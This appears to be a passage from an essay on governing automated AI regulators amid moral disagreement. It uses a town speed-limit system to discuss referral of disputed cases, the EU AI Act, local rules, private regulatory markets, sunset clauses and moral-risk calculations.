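Without such a vote, officials and companies may settle disputed questions between themselves. In *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, Goodwin and Salem (2026) argue that when governments rely on private AI, policy is made in procurement contracts, with no public input. They discuss Anthropic's refusal to let the Department of Defense use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, and in March 2026 a judge temporarily blocked the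 designation. People can agree with either side and still think Congress should decide how far the government may watch its citizens.

O'Keefe admits that a divided Congress might approve very little, but argues that automating the executive branch without stronger oversight would be disastrous. He suggests that Congress set up its own office of AI experts, with separate staff for the majority and the minority. A default ban favors whoever would rather have no system. Such a ban is easier to defend for prosecutions, where a government could use AI to go after its opponents, than for software that sends inspectors to leaking pipelines. O'Keefe would leave many agencies' work entirely outside the ban.

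### Recognising a disputed case

One of Eckersley's suggestions was that a system ask a person when it cannot rank its options. Asking about everything would save little work, so the system needs a way to tell which cases people dispute.

Bajgar and Horenovsky would have the system ask when it is unsure what adjudicators would decide. But a system can be sure of the decision even when the adjudicators are divided. It might be 99 per cent certain, for instance, that the town's five councillors would vote three to two. Its confidence in that prediction doesn't measure how many people would reject the result.

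A more direct test is to work out each case under all the weights that people hold. With the five councillors' weights of 150,000, 200,000, 300,000, 400,000 and 500,000 hours per life, the system could treat three roads as follows (the school lane and the bypass are new examples):

| Road | Hours lost per death prevented | Councillors who would lower the limit | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
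| School lane | 120,000 | 5 of 5 | Lowers the limit |
| Ten-kilometre road | 243,000 | 3 of 5 | Refers the case to the council |
| Bypass | 600,000 | None | Keeps the limit |

The system can deal with the first and last roads even if the councillors do not agree on a weight. Hofweber and colleagues' stakeholder models could extend the test to groups of residents, if the models represented those groups faithfully.

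However, one person with an extreme view can make almost every case disputed. If the council also counts a resident who would give up ten million hours to save a life, the bypass has to go to the council too. Someone therefore has to decide whose disagreement counts. Estlund faces the same difficulty with his "qualified" points of view.

The test also detects disagreements only about things the designers included. If the calculation leaves out noise, the system will not detect that residents disagree about it. So people also need to be able to challenge decisions that the system classified as easy. *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) describes this ability as critical to fairness and adds that challenges can reveal errors that affect many people. Green warns that a right to human review puts the burden on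 people a decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or money to use that right.

### When there are too many disputed cases

Suppose the town's system handles 1,000 cases a month on speed limits, exemptions and appeals, and refers 8 per cent of them, or 80, to the council. If the council has time for only 20 a month, the backlog grows by 60 a month and reaches 720 after a year.

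The council could spend a quarter of the time on each case, but hurried reviewers are more likely to approve whatever the software suggests. It could let cases wait, which leaves the old limits in place and suits the drivers. Or the system could refer a case only if at least two councillors disagree with the rest, which shortens the queue by ignoring any councillor who disagrees alone.

Bajgar and Horenovsky would add more reviewers through a hierarchy of commissions that could grow with the number of cases. Local bodies could ask higher ones about new principles, as national courts in the EU ask the European Court of Justice. Only a small minority of cases would reach the official bodies, and private firms would supply most of the judgements that systems learn from. This might provide enough capacity, but the firms would then answer many of the disputed questions.

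The council could instead rule on types of case. If the 80 cases fall into six types, it has to make only six rulings, which the system can apply to close matches. The queue should shrink as the rulings accumulate, unless many cases differ in ways that matter, like those of the father with the sick child and the son with the dying mother.

Some decisions cannot wait, such as what an automated car should do when it cannot avoid hitting someone. Germany's 2017 ethics commission on automated driving concluded that a real choice between one life and another depends on the particular situation, so nobody can fully standardise such decisions or program them in a way that is beyond ethical question. The commission did agree that cars must ignore people's age, sex and other personal features, and must put people before animals and property. It also thought that manufacturers might be justified in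 programming cars to reduce the number of people injured.

But a car with half a second left before a crash cannot refer the case to anyone and must respond on its own. If its engineers have programmed it to brake and stay in its lane, they have given it a rule for dilemmas, even if they don't think of it as one. The commission's refusal to standardise these decisions may have kept the state from ranking victims, but people still have to choose a default in advance and review what happened after an accident. The commission suggested that an independent public agency collect the lessons of such accidents, so that people could at least change the default before the next one.

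### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, contains shared prohibitions and a duty of human oversight. Its first prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. Among other things, they forbid predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits, and scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. Police may not use live face recognition in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack.

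Even this short list leaves some choices in dispute. People who agree that a welfare office should not punish claimants disproportionately for their behaviour may still disagree about which punishments are disproportionate.

The EU's 2026 amendments to the Act entered into force on 27 July. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they add bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, and postpone the duties for high-risk systems, including Article 14 on human oversight. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive fields such as policing, welfare and the courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

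Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The article also mentions the tendency to rely on a system too much. Organisations that use such systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These conditions are sensible, but Green's objection still applies, because an official with the power to override a system can use that power badly. The Act also does not require a system to recognise cases that depend on a dispute about values, so a council that wants such cases referred to it must write this into its own rules.

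## Local rules, temporary rules and not building

When councils write their own rules, neighbouring towns can have different ones. If two towns value a life differently, each can set that value in its own traffic system without having to persuade the other. A town can also try a system for a limited time before committing to it, or decide not to have one.

### A rule for each community

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that much research on aligning AI with human values relies on a hidden assumption that people with enough time, information and reasoning ability, free from bias and coercion, would eventually agree on a single ethics. They call this the "Axiom of Rational Convergence". Five of the six authors work at Google DeepMind, though they write in their own names.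 They compare the assumption to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Replacing that axiom gives a different geometry that is just as consistent and works on a sphere, where Euclid's does not. Researchers can likewise drop the assumption of convergence and design AI for people who continue to disagree.

Leibo and colleagues doubt that more education, information and time would bring people to agree on values, because these have not ended many disputes, such as whether a fair share is an equal share or depends on need or effort. They also think that societies hold together without this agreement. For example, a man who loses a lawsuit may accept the ruling because he accepts the court's authority, fears the police, or does so out of habit.

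Nobody has observed people reasoning under ideal conditions, so the assumption that they would eventually agree might still be true. But a council has to set a speed limit this year, and it gains little from knowing that its residents would agree after a thousand years of discussion. Planning around disagreement is therefore practical even if Leibo and colleagues are wrong about convergence. They accept that better information can settle some disputes, but they go too far when they decline to assume convergence on factual questions as well. A trial on the road could show which of two crash forecasts is better.

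They propose four principles for designing AI:

1. A system should know the setting it acts in.
2. Each community should shape the norms of the systems it uses.
3. Systems should keep learning from approval and criticism.
4. Authority should lie with several overlapping bodies, from users and app developers to regulators.

For example, a company could train one general model with basic safety limits, and others could adapt it to each community. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which builds on this work, cites methods that let different populations steer a system without averaging their preferences.

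Local rules can reduce the number of people who live under a rule they reject. Suppose 1,000 people live on each side of the river:

| | Want a limit of 50 | Want a limit of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Northbank | 800 | 200 |
| Southbank | 300 | 700 |

If Northbank and Southbank vote together, 50 wins by 1,100 to 900, and 900 people lose. If each town votes separately, Northbank gets 50, Southbank gets 60, and only 500 people lose. Unlike Mishra's narrow alignment, which would give each group its own model, voting by town puts only one rule on each road.

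### Public goals and private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a way for governments to set different goals without each having to invent its own technology. For self-driving cars, it would work roughly like this:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate.
2. Private regulators, which may be companies or non-profit organisations, develop ways to achieve it. To get a licence, they have to show the government that their methods work.
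3. Each car company has to buy regulation from a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and can switch.
4. The government measures the results, and suspends or revokes the licence of a regulator that fails.

A private regulator might collect data from the cars and use machine learning to detect dangerous driving. It might even change the cars' software, which would make its system an automated regulator in the full sense. Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments can build such tools, because governments struggle to hire the best engineers and give them little incentive to invent. Both have a stake in the question, since Hadfield was an adviser to OpenAI when they wrote the paper and Clark is a founder of Anthropic.

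Under this proposal, countries could disagree about methods as well as goals. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven regulators that check whether face recognition treats demographic groups alike. Three inspect the training data, three run statistical tests on the system in use, and one convenes panels of people, like juries. One country might license all seven, while another rejects the panels and a third rejects the data inspectors. A company would choose a regulator licensed in the countries where it wants to sell. Hadfield and Clark think this is more realistic than a single world standard. They point out that an international effort to harmonise medical device rules began in 1992 and failed after twenty years.

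Advocates of private AI regulators want elected governments to make the value choices, and they criticise existing AI policy for leaving many of these to engineers on standards committees. But their scheme achieves this only if the outcome the government requires covers everything people care about. Suppose a government allows at most two road deaths a year in a city. One private regulator meets the target by slowing cars near schools, and another by sending most traffic through Eastside. If the second regulator costs less, car companies will choose it, and Eastside will get the noise and fumes without anyone having voted for this.

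Hadfield and Clark also allow governments to state the outcome as a principle, such as a "reasonably low" number of accidents. A private regulator would then have to choose the number, as the programmer did when the council asked for "safe and efficient roads".

### Harms that cross the river

Suppose Northbank is considering a power plant that would save its residents 10 units of money and do 4 units of harm to their health. Smoke blown across the river would do another 9 units of harm in Southbank. Northbank would gain 6 units overall, so its residents might approve the plant unanimously, even though the two towns together would lose 3. An automated regulator that followed Northbank's values perfectly would let the plant open.

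Leibo and colleagues recognise that one community's norms often affect outsiders, such as when a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. They rely on courts, legislatures and negotiation to settle such conflicts. The towns need some authority above them both to deal with the smoke. The towns may disagree about what it should decide, so they still need a fair procedure, but local rules leave that authority with fewer questions to answer.

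The principle of subsidiarity offers some guidance about which questions these should be. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), following the political philosopher Andreas Follesdal, explains that a higher authority may have to act on problems that local ones cannot handle, but that local self-government is also valuable in itself. A community may therefore reasonably keep control of matters that mainly affect its own members, even if a central body would be more efficient. So Northbank has a strong claim to choose its own speed limit but a weak claim to choose how much smoke Southbank breathes.

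*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI. It recommends international coordination to prevent catastrophic concentrations of power, but would otherwise let societies experiment with how they balance power. By the same reasoning, a country could reasonably set its own rules for how a chatbot discusses religion, but should not have the final say on how closely companies monitor AI agents that can break into computers abroad.

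Sharing authority also has drawbacks. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026), a paper on economic planning, lists duplicated work, inconsistent standards, delay, and extra points where someone can veto a decision. If the towns need each other's consent for every small source of smoke, either one can keep an older, dirtier plant running by refusing to approve its replacement.

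### Minorities inside a community

In the speed limit vote, 300 people in Southbank wanted a limit of 50. They would have got it if both towns had voted together, but with separate votes they have to live with 60. Local rules reduced the number of losers overall by giving these 300 less protection.

Leibo and colleagues say little about minorities within a community, beyond requiring communities to respect "broader societal constraints" when they adapt a system. One of their examples suggests that minorities may depend heavily on this requirement. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the US government forced states to desegregate their schools. Leibo and colleagues use the example to show that people may obey a law they dislike, but the national government was also protecting a minority from local majorities who wanted to keep their own rule.

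An adult who hates Southbank's speed limit can move to Northbank if she can afford it. But if most people in a religious town vote for an automated filter that hides websites about leaving their faith, a teenager with doubts cannot easily move, and the filter hides information that might help her. If people enforced the rule instead, a sympathetic librarian might help her find it. The case for local rules is much weaker when a rule controls what members can learn or whether they can leave.

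### Competition toward lax rules

Both towns may also end up with rules that neither wants. Suppose a company will build a factory worth 10 points in whichever town has laxer pollution rules, and will toss a coin if the rules are the same. A town loses 4 points if its rules are lax, because its existing plants then pollute more. If both towns stay strict, each can expect 5 points. If only Northbank relaxes its rules, it gets 6 and Southbank gets nothing. Southbank then does better by relaxing its rules too, and each town can expect 1 point instead of 5, even though neither town's values have changed.

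Private regulators might compete in the same way, by offering to overlook their customers' breaches. Hadfield and Clark want them to compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they achieve the government's goals, so a regulator that misses those goals can lose its licence. How well this works depends on how often the government checks. Suppose a regulator can earn an extra 10 million euros a year by being lenient, and would lose a licence worth 200 million if the government found out. Leniency is profitable if the chance of being caught is 2 per cent a year, because the expected loss is only 4 million, but not if the chance is 10 per cent, because the expected loss is then 20 million.

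Hadfield and Clark discuss two failures of this kind of oversight. Before the financial crisis of 2008, credit rating agencies faced neither liability for their errors nor formal government oversight. The US aviation authority had too little money to supervise the checks on Boeing's 737 MAX, two of which crashed. They hope their proposal would make oversight easier, because a government would watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and competing regulators would report each other.

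They also warn that governments may rely on each other's checks until nobody does enough of them, and that two or three companies are too few to support several competing regulators. The developers of the most capable AI models may be too few as well. If they had only one licensed regulator, a government could hardly revoke that regulator's licence without leaving the companies unregulated.

### A trial that ends by default

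A council that is unsure about a system can attach a sunset clause, which ends the system's authority on a fixed date unless the council renews it. If one of the five councillors abstains and the others split two to two, the system's opponents do not have the votes to repeal it, but the clause ends it anyway because its supporters do not have the votes to renew it. The clause therefore favours people who object to the system, which may be fair if the council adopted the system without broad agreement.

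A trial needs a date, but the council also needs to say beforehand what it will measure and which result would end the system. Otherwise supporters can count whatever happens as a success. Amsterdam's pilot of its welfare model had such targets, and the city withdrew the model when the pilot missed them.

*Envisioning Communities* (Bondi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) recommends introducing a system in steps. It cites Germany's test routes for self-driving cars, where limits on how much the cars may do alone are relaxed once the cars meet certain criteria. The town could similarly start with recommendations for a few roads and allow automatic changes only if the forecasts prove accurate.

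The measurement may take longer than the council expects. Suppose the ten-kilometre road averages one death a year and a limit of 50 would halve that. The chance of a year without deaths would be 61 per cent under the lower limit and 37 per cent under the old one, so one such year on one road is weak evidence. With twenty such roads, the lower limit would reduce the expected number of deaths from twenty a year to ten. If it made no difference, a year with ten or fewer deaths would happen by chance only about once in a hundred years. But a larger trial also does more harm if the limit is a mistake.

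A trial could help with disagreement about the value of a life, although it cannot settle it. Residents would find out how the system affects their own journeys and sleep before they vote again, a chance that parents in Boston never had. Even then, a quiet vote to renew may reflect acquiescence rather than agreement.

### When withdrawal becomes unrealistic

A sunset clause is useful only if the council can do without the system when the date arrives. Suppose everyone comes to agree that the system does 100,000 euros of net harm a year. If the council looks four years ahead, withdrawing the system is worth 400,000 euros. In the first year, the old signs are in storage and the traffic officers still work for the town, so going back costs 50,000 euros and the council should withdraw the system. By the fifth year, the officers have left, the town has sold the signs, and the ambulance service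 plans its routes with the system's data. If going back then costs 600,000 euros, the council will renew the system even though everyone thinks it is harmful.

The council can slow this process by paying to preserve the alternative. It could keep some officers, require the supplier to hand over its data in a usable form, and switch the system off for one week a year. If the town cannot manage that week, the council learns that it depends on the system while it still has time to act. These measures cost money every year, and a council that bought the system to save money will be tempted to stop paying for them.

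Withdrawing an AI regulator is already unrealistic if nobody who remembers how to do its work is left, or if there is more work than people can do. For example, if a monitor checks 100,000 actions by AI agents every day, a company cannot replace it with staff overnight, so it can safely withdraw the monitor only if it also stops the agents. If the company's customers depend on the agents, the monitor is permanent in practice, and the company should choose the monitor's values as carefully as if it had no expiry date.

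### Deciding not to build

Bondi and colleagues are among the few AI researchers who plan for ending a project because people disagree about values. They write about "AI for social good", such as systems that help fight tuberculosis or poaching, and think the affected communities should decide what counts as good. They draw on the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which judges a policy by what it enables people to do and be. Under this approach, a gain in total welfare is not enough if it deprives some people of basic freedoms.

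Bondi and colleagues suggest that researchers and community representatives agree at the start on how a project could end, and that the representatives have the power to end it. Consultation should come early, so that researchers discover disagreements before they have spent years on the project. For example, researchers who want to stop poaching may find that local people consider it acceptable to hunt elephants. The two sides can then look for a shared aim through discussion or methods from social choice. If this does not work, Bondi and colleagues say, the researchers may have to end the project.

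They do not want a simple majority to decide, because a majority might approve a polluting factory beside a river even if the people who live there object. But they do not say exactly who could end a project if the representatives disagree. If any single representative can end it, that person has a veto over everyone else, but if it takes a majority, the people by the river may still be outvoted.

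*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) makes a related proposal for high-risk systems. Community members would be paid to serve on steering bodies with authority over deployment thresholds, and this authority would be written into contracts or regulation. That would prevent an agency from going ahead despite the members' objections, as Amsterdam did when its Participation Council objected.

Other researchers would refuse to build some systems because the systems cannot work. Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, calls these "Impossible AI" and discusses examples from the literature, such as software meant to identify criminality or sexual orientation from a face. Refusing for this reason requires little moral agreement, since people with opposite views about policing can agree not to buy a device that doesn't work. Sharma also mentions that Los Angeles, New York and Chicago shelved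 certain predictive policing systems, and that Oakland and Santa Cruz banned them. Critics there objected to bias as well as to poor results, so these cases do not show that doubts about accuracy alone were enough to stop the systems.

Sharma describes a broader argument by Wang and colleagues about systems that predict what individuals will do and base decisions on the predictions. Wang and colleagues consider these systems so flawed in their current uses that people should treat them as "presumptively illegitimate" until a developer shows otherwise, which is less strict than a ban. The presumption would apply to a system that predicts which drivers will speed, but not to one that adjusts the limit for everyone when it rains.

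### Who pays for a refusal

A council that refuses a traffic system is still responsible for the road, whereas an outside researcher can end a project and leave. If the council keeps the limit at 60 for five years and the engineers' forecast is right, two or three more people will die than under a lower limit, and drivers will save about 610,000 hours. Refusing therefore has the same effect as choosing a low value for a life, although the council never voted for one.

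The people harmed by a decision not to build are often hard to identify. If a speed limiter stops a father from reaching the hospital, he knows whom to blame. If a pedestrian dies because the town had no limiter, her death looks like any other road death, and her family may never learn that the council had considered a system that might have saved her. Councillors who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to refuse such systems too often.

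Refusing to build can also leave existing problems in place. If an agency rejects every automated check on power plants, Eastside's residents will still live with the smoke and rely on overworked inspectors. The philosopher Robinson (2023) warns in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* that we give up most of what we could gain from AI if we never let it make decisions over which people morally disagree. An agency that refuses should therefore say what it will do instead, such as hiring more inspectors.

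### Choosing by moral risk

Robinson also proposes a way to choose among three kinds of response to moral disagreement. A designer can give an AI system a moral theory or principle to apply. The system can look for a compromise, for example by counting votes. Or it can treat people's disagreement as evidence about which moral view is true, and take the uncertainty into account when it acts.

She thinks applying a theory is the weakest response, because people disagree about the theory, and principles that everyone accepts leave too many cases open. She finds neither compromise nor weighing evidence better in general. People may also disagree about which response to choose. For example, some people think a seat belt law saves lives, others think it violates their freedom, and they may also disagree about whether a vote should settle the matter. A designer can add a method for resolving that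 second dispute, but people can dispute that method too. The designer has to start somewhere, and any starting point might be a moral mistake.

Robinson concludes that designers should choose the response with the least moral risk, by which she means the chance of being morally wrong together with what would be lost. The least risky response depends on the details. A system that guesses people's views on health care from their Amazon purchases and then takes a vote might be riskier than one that learns from moral philosophers, but the vote might be safer if the system had better information about people's views.

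Her argument is about how an AI system should decide, and she sets aside whether to use one. But a footnote mentions that people can also reduce moral risk by keeping AI out of especially sensitive decisions, such as when to launch nuclear missiles. Her test can therefore also be applied to whether to build a system. It is less absolute than the argument from moral ignorance because it counts what people lose by waiting.

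### Full automation, advice or no system

Suppose a councillor is unsure which of two moral views is right. On the favourable view, the traffic system's values are sound and it does a lot of good. On the unfavourable view, it wrongs the people it regulates. She scores each option under both views, compared with having no system (the scores are invented):

| Option | If the favourable view is right | If the unfavourable view is right |
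|---|---|---|
| Full automation | +10 | −30 |
| Advice to an official | +6 | −5 |
| No system | 0 | 0 |

Let *p* be her credence in the favourable view, meaning how likely she thinks it is to be right. The expected scores are

full automation: 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 30

advice: 6*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 5

Advice beats no system when 11*p* is greater than 5, which requires *p* to be above 5/11, or about 45.5 per cent. Full automation beats advice when 40*p* − 30 is greater than 11*p* − 5, which requires *p* to be above 25/29, or about 86.2 per cent.

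| Credence in the favourable view | Full automation | Advice | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −14 | −0.6 | No system |
| 60% | −6 | +1.6 | Advice |
| 80% | +2 | +3.8 | Advice |
| 90% | +6 | +4.9 | Full automation |

At 80 per cent, full automation is better than no system but worse than advice. A councillor who compared it only with no system would therefore choose the wrong option by her own standards.

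The result depends heavily on the scores. If a tested way to reverse full automation cut its loss from 30 to 10, the threshold above which it beats advice would fall from about 86 per cent to about 56. The council might therefore do better to spend its time making the system reversible than trying to become more certain about ethics. Advice could also be riskier than it looks, because officials may approve whatever the software suggests. If they did so half the time, and advice was as risky as full automation in those cases, advice would beat no system only above about 69 per cent.

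The calculation also assumes that both views use the same scale. Someone who thinks that automated punishment violates human dignity may deny that any number of saved hours could make up for it. If the unfavourable scores were twice as large, the two thresholds would rise to about 63 and 93 per cent. The councillor must also be willing to act on averages. If she cared only about avoiding the worst outcome, she would choose no system unless she was certain of the favourable view. Having no system scores zero only as a baseline for comparison, and on the favourable view refusing still gives up 6 or 10 points.

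It is also unclear where *p* should come from. Even if 60 per cent of residents hold the favourable view, that does not mean the view has a 60 per cent chance of being right. Robinson notes that people may agree on what would prove a cinema is open, but often disagree about what counts as evidence for a moral claim.

Even with perfect scores, the calculation would not settle who has the right to decide. A councillor with 90 per cent credence would automate the road and a neighbour with 40 per cent credence would choose no system, but neither can impose the result on the other just by showing her calculation. The councillor could reasonably use it to decide how to vote, but an engineer with the same figures would still need the council's approval before installing anything.
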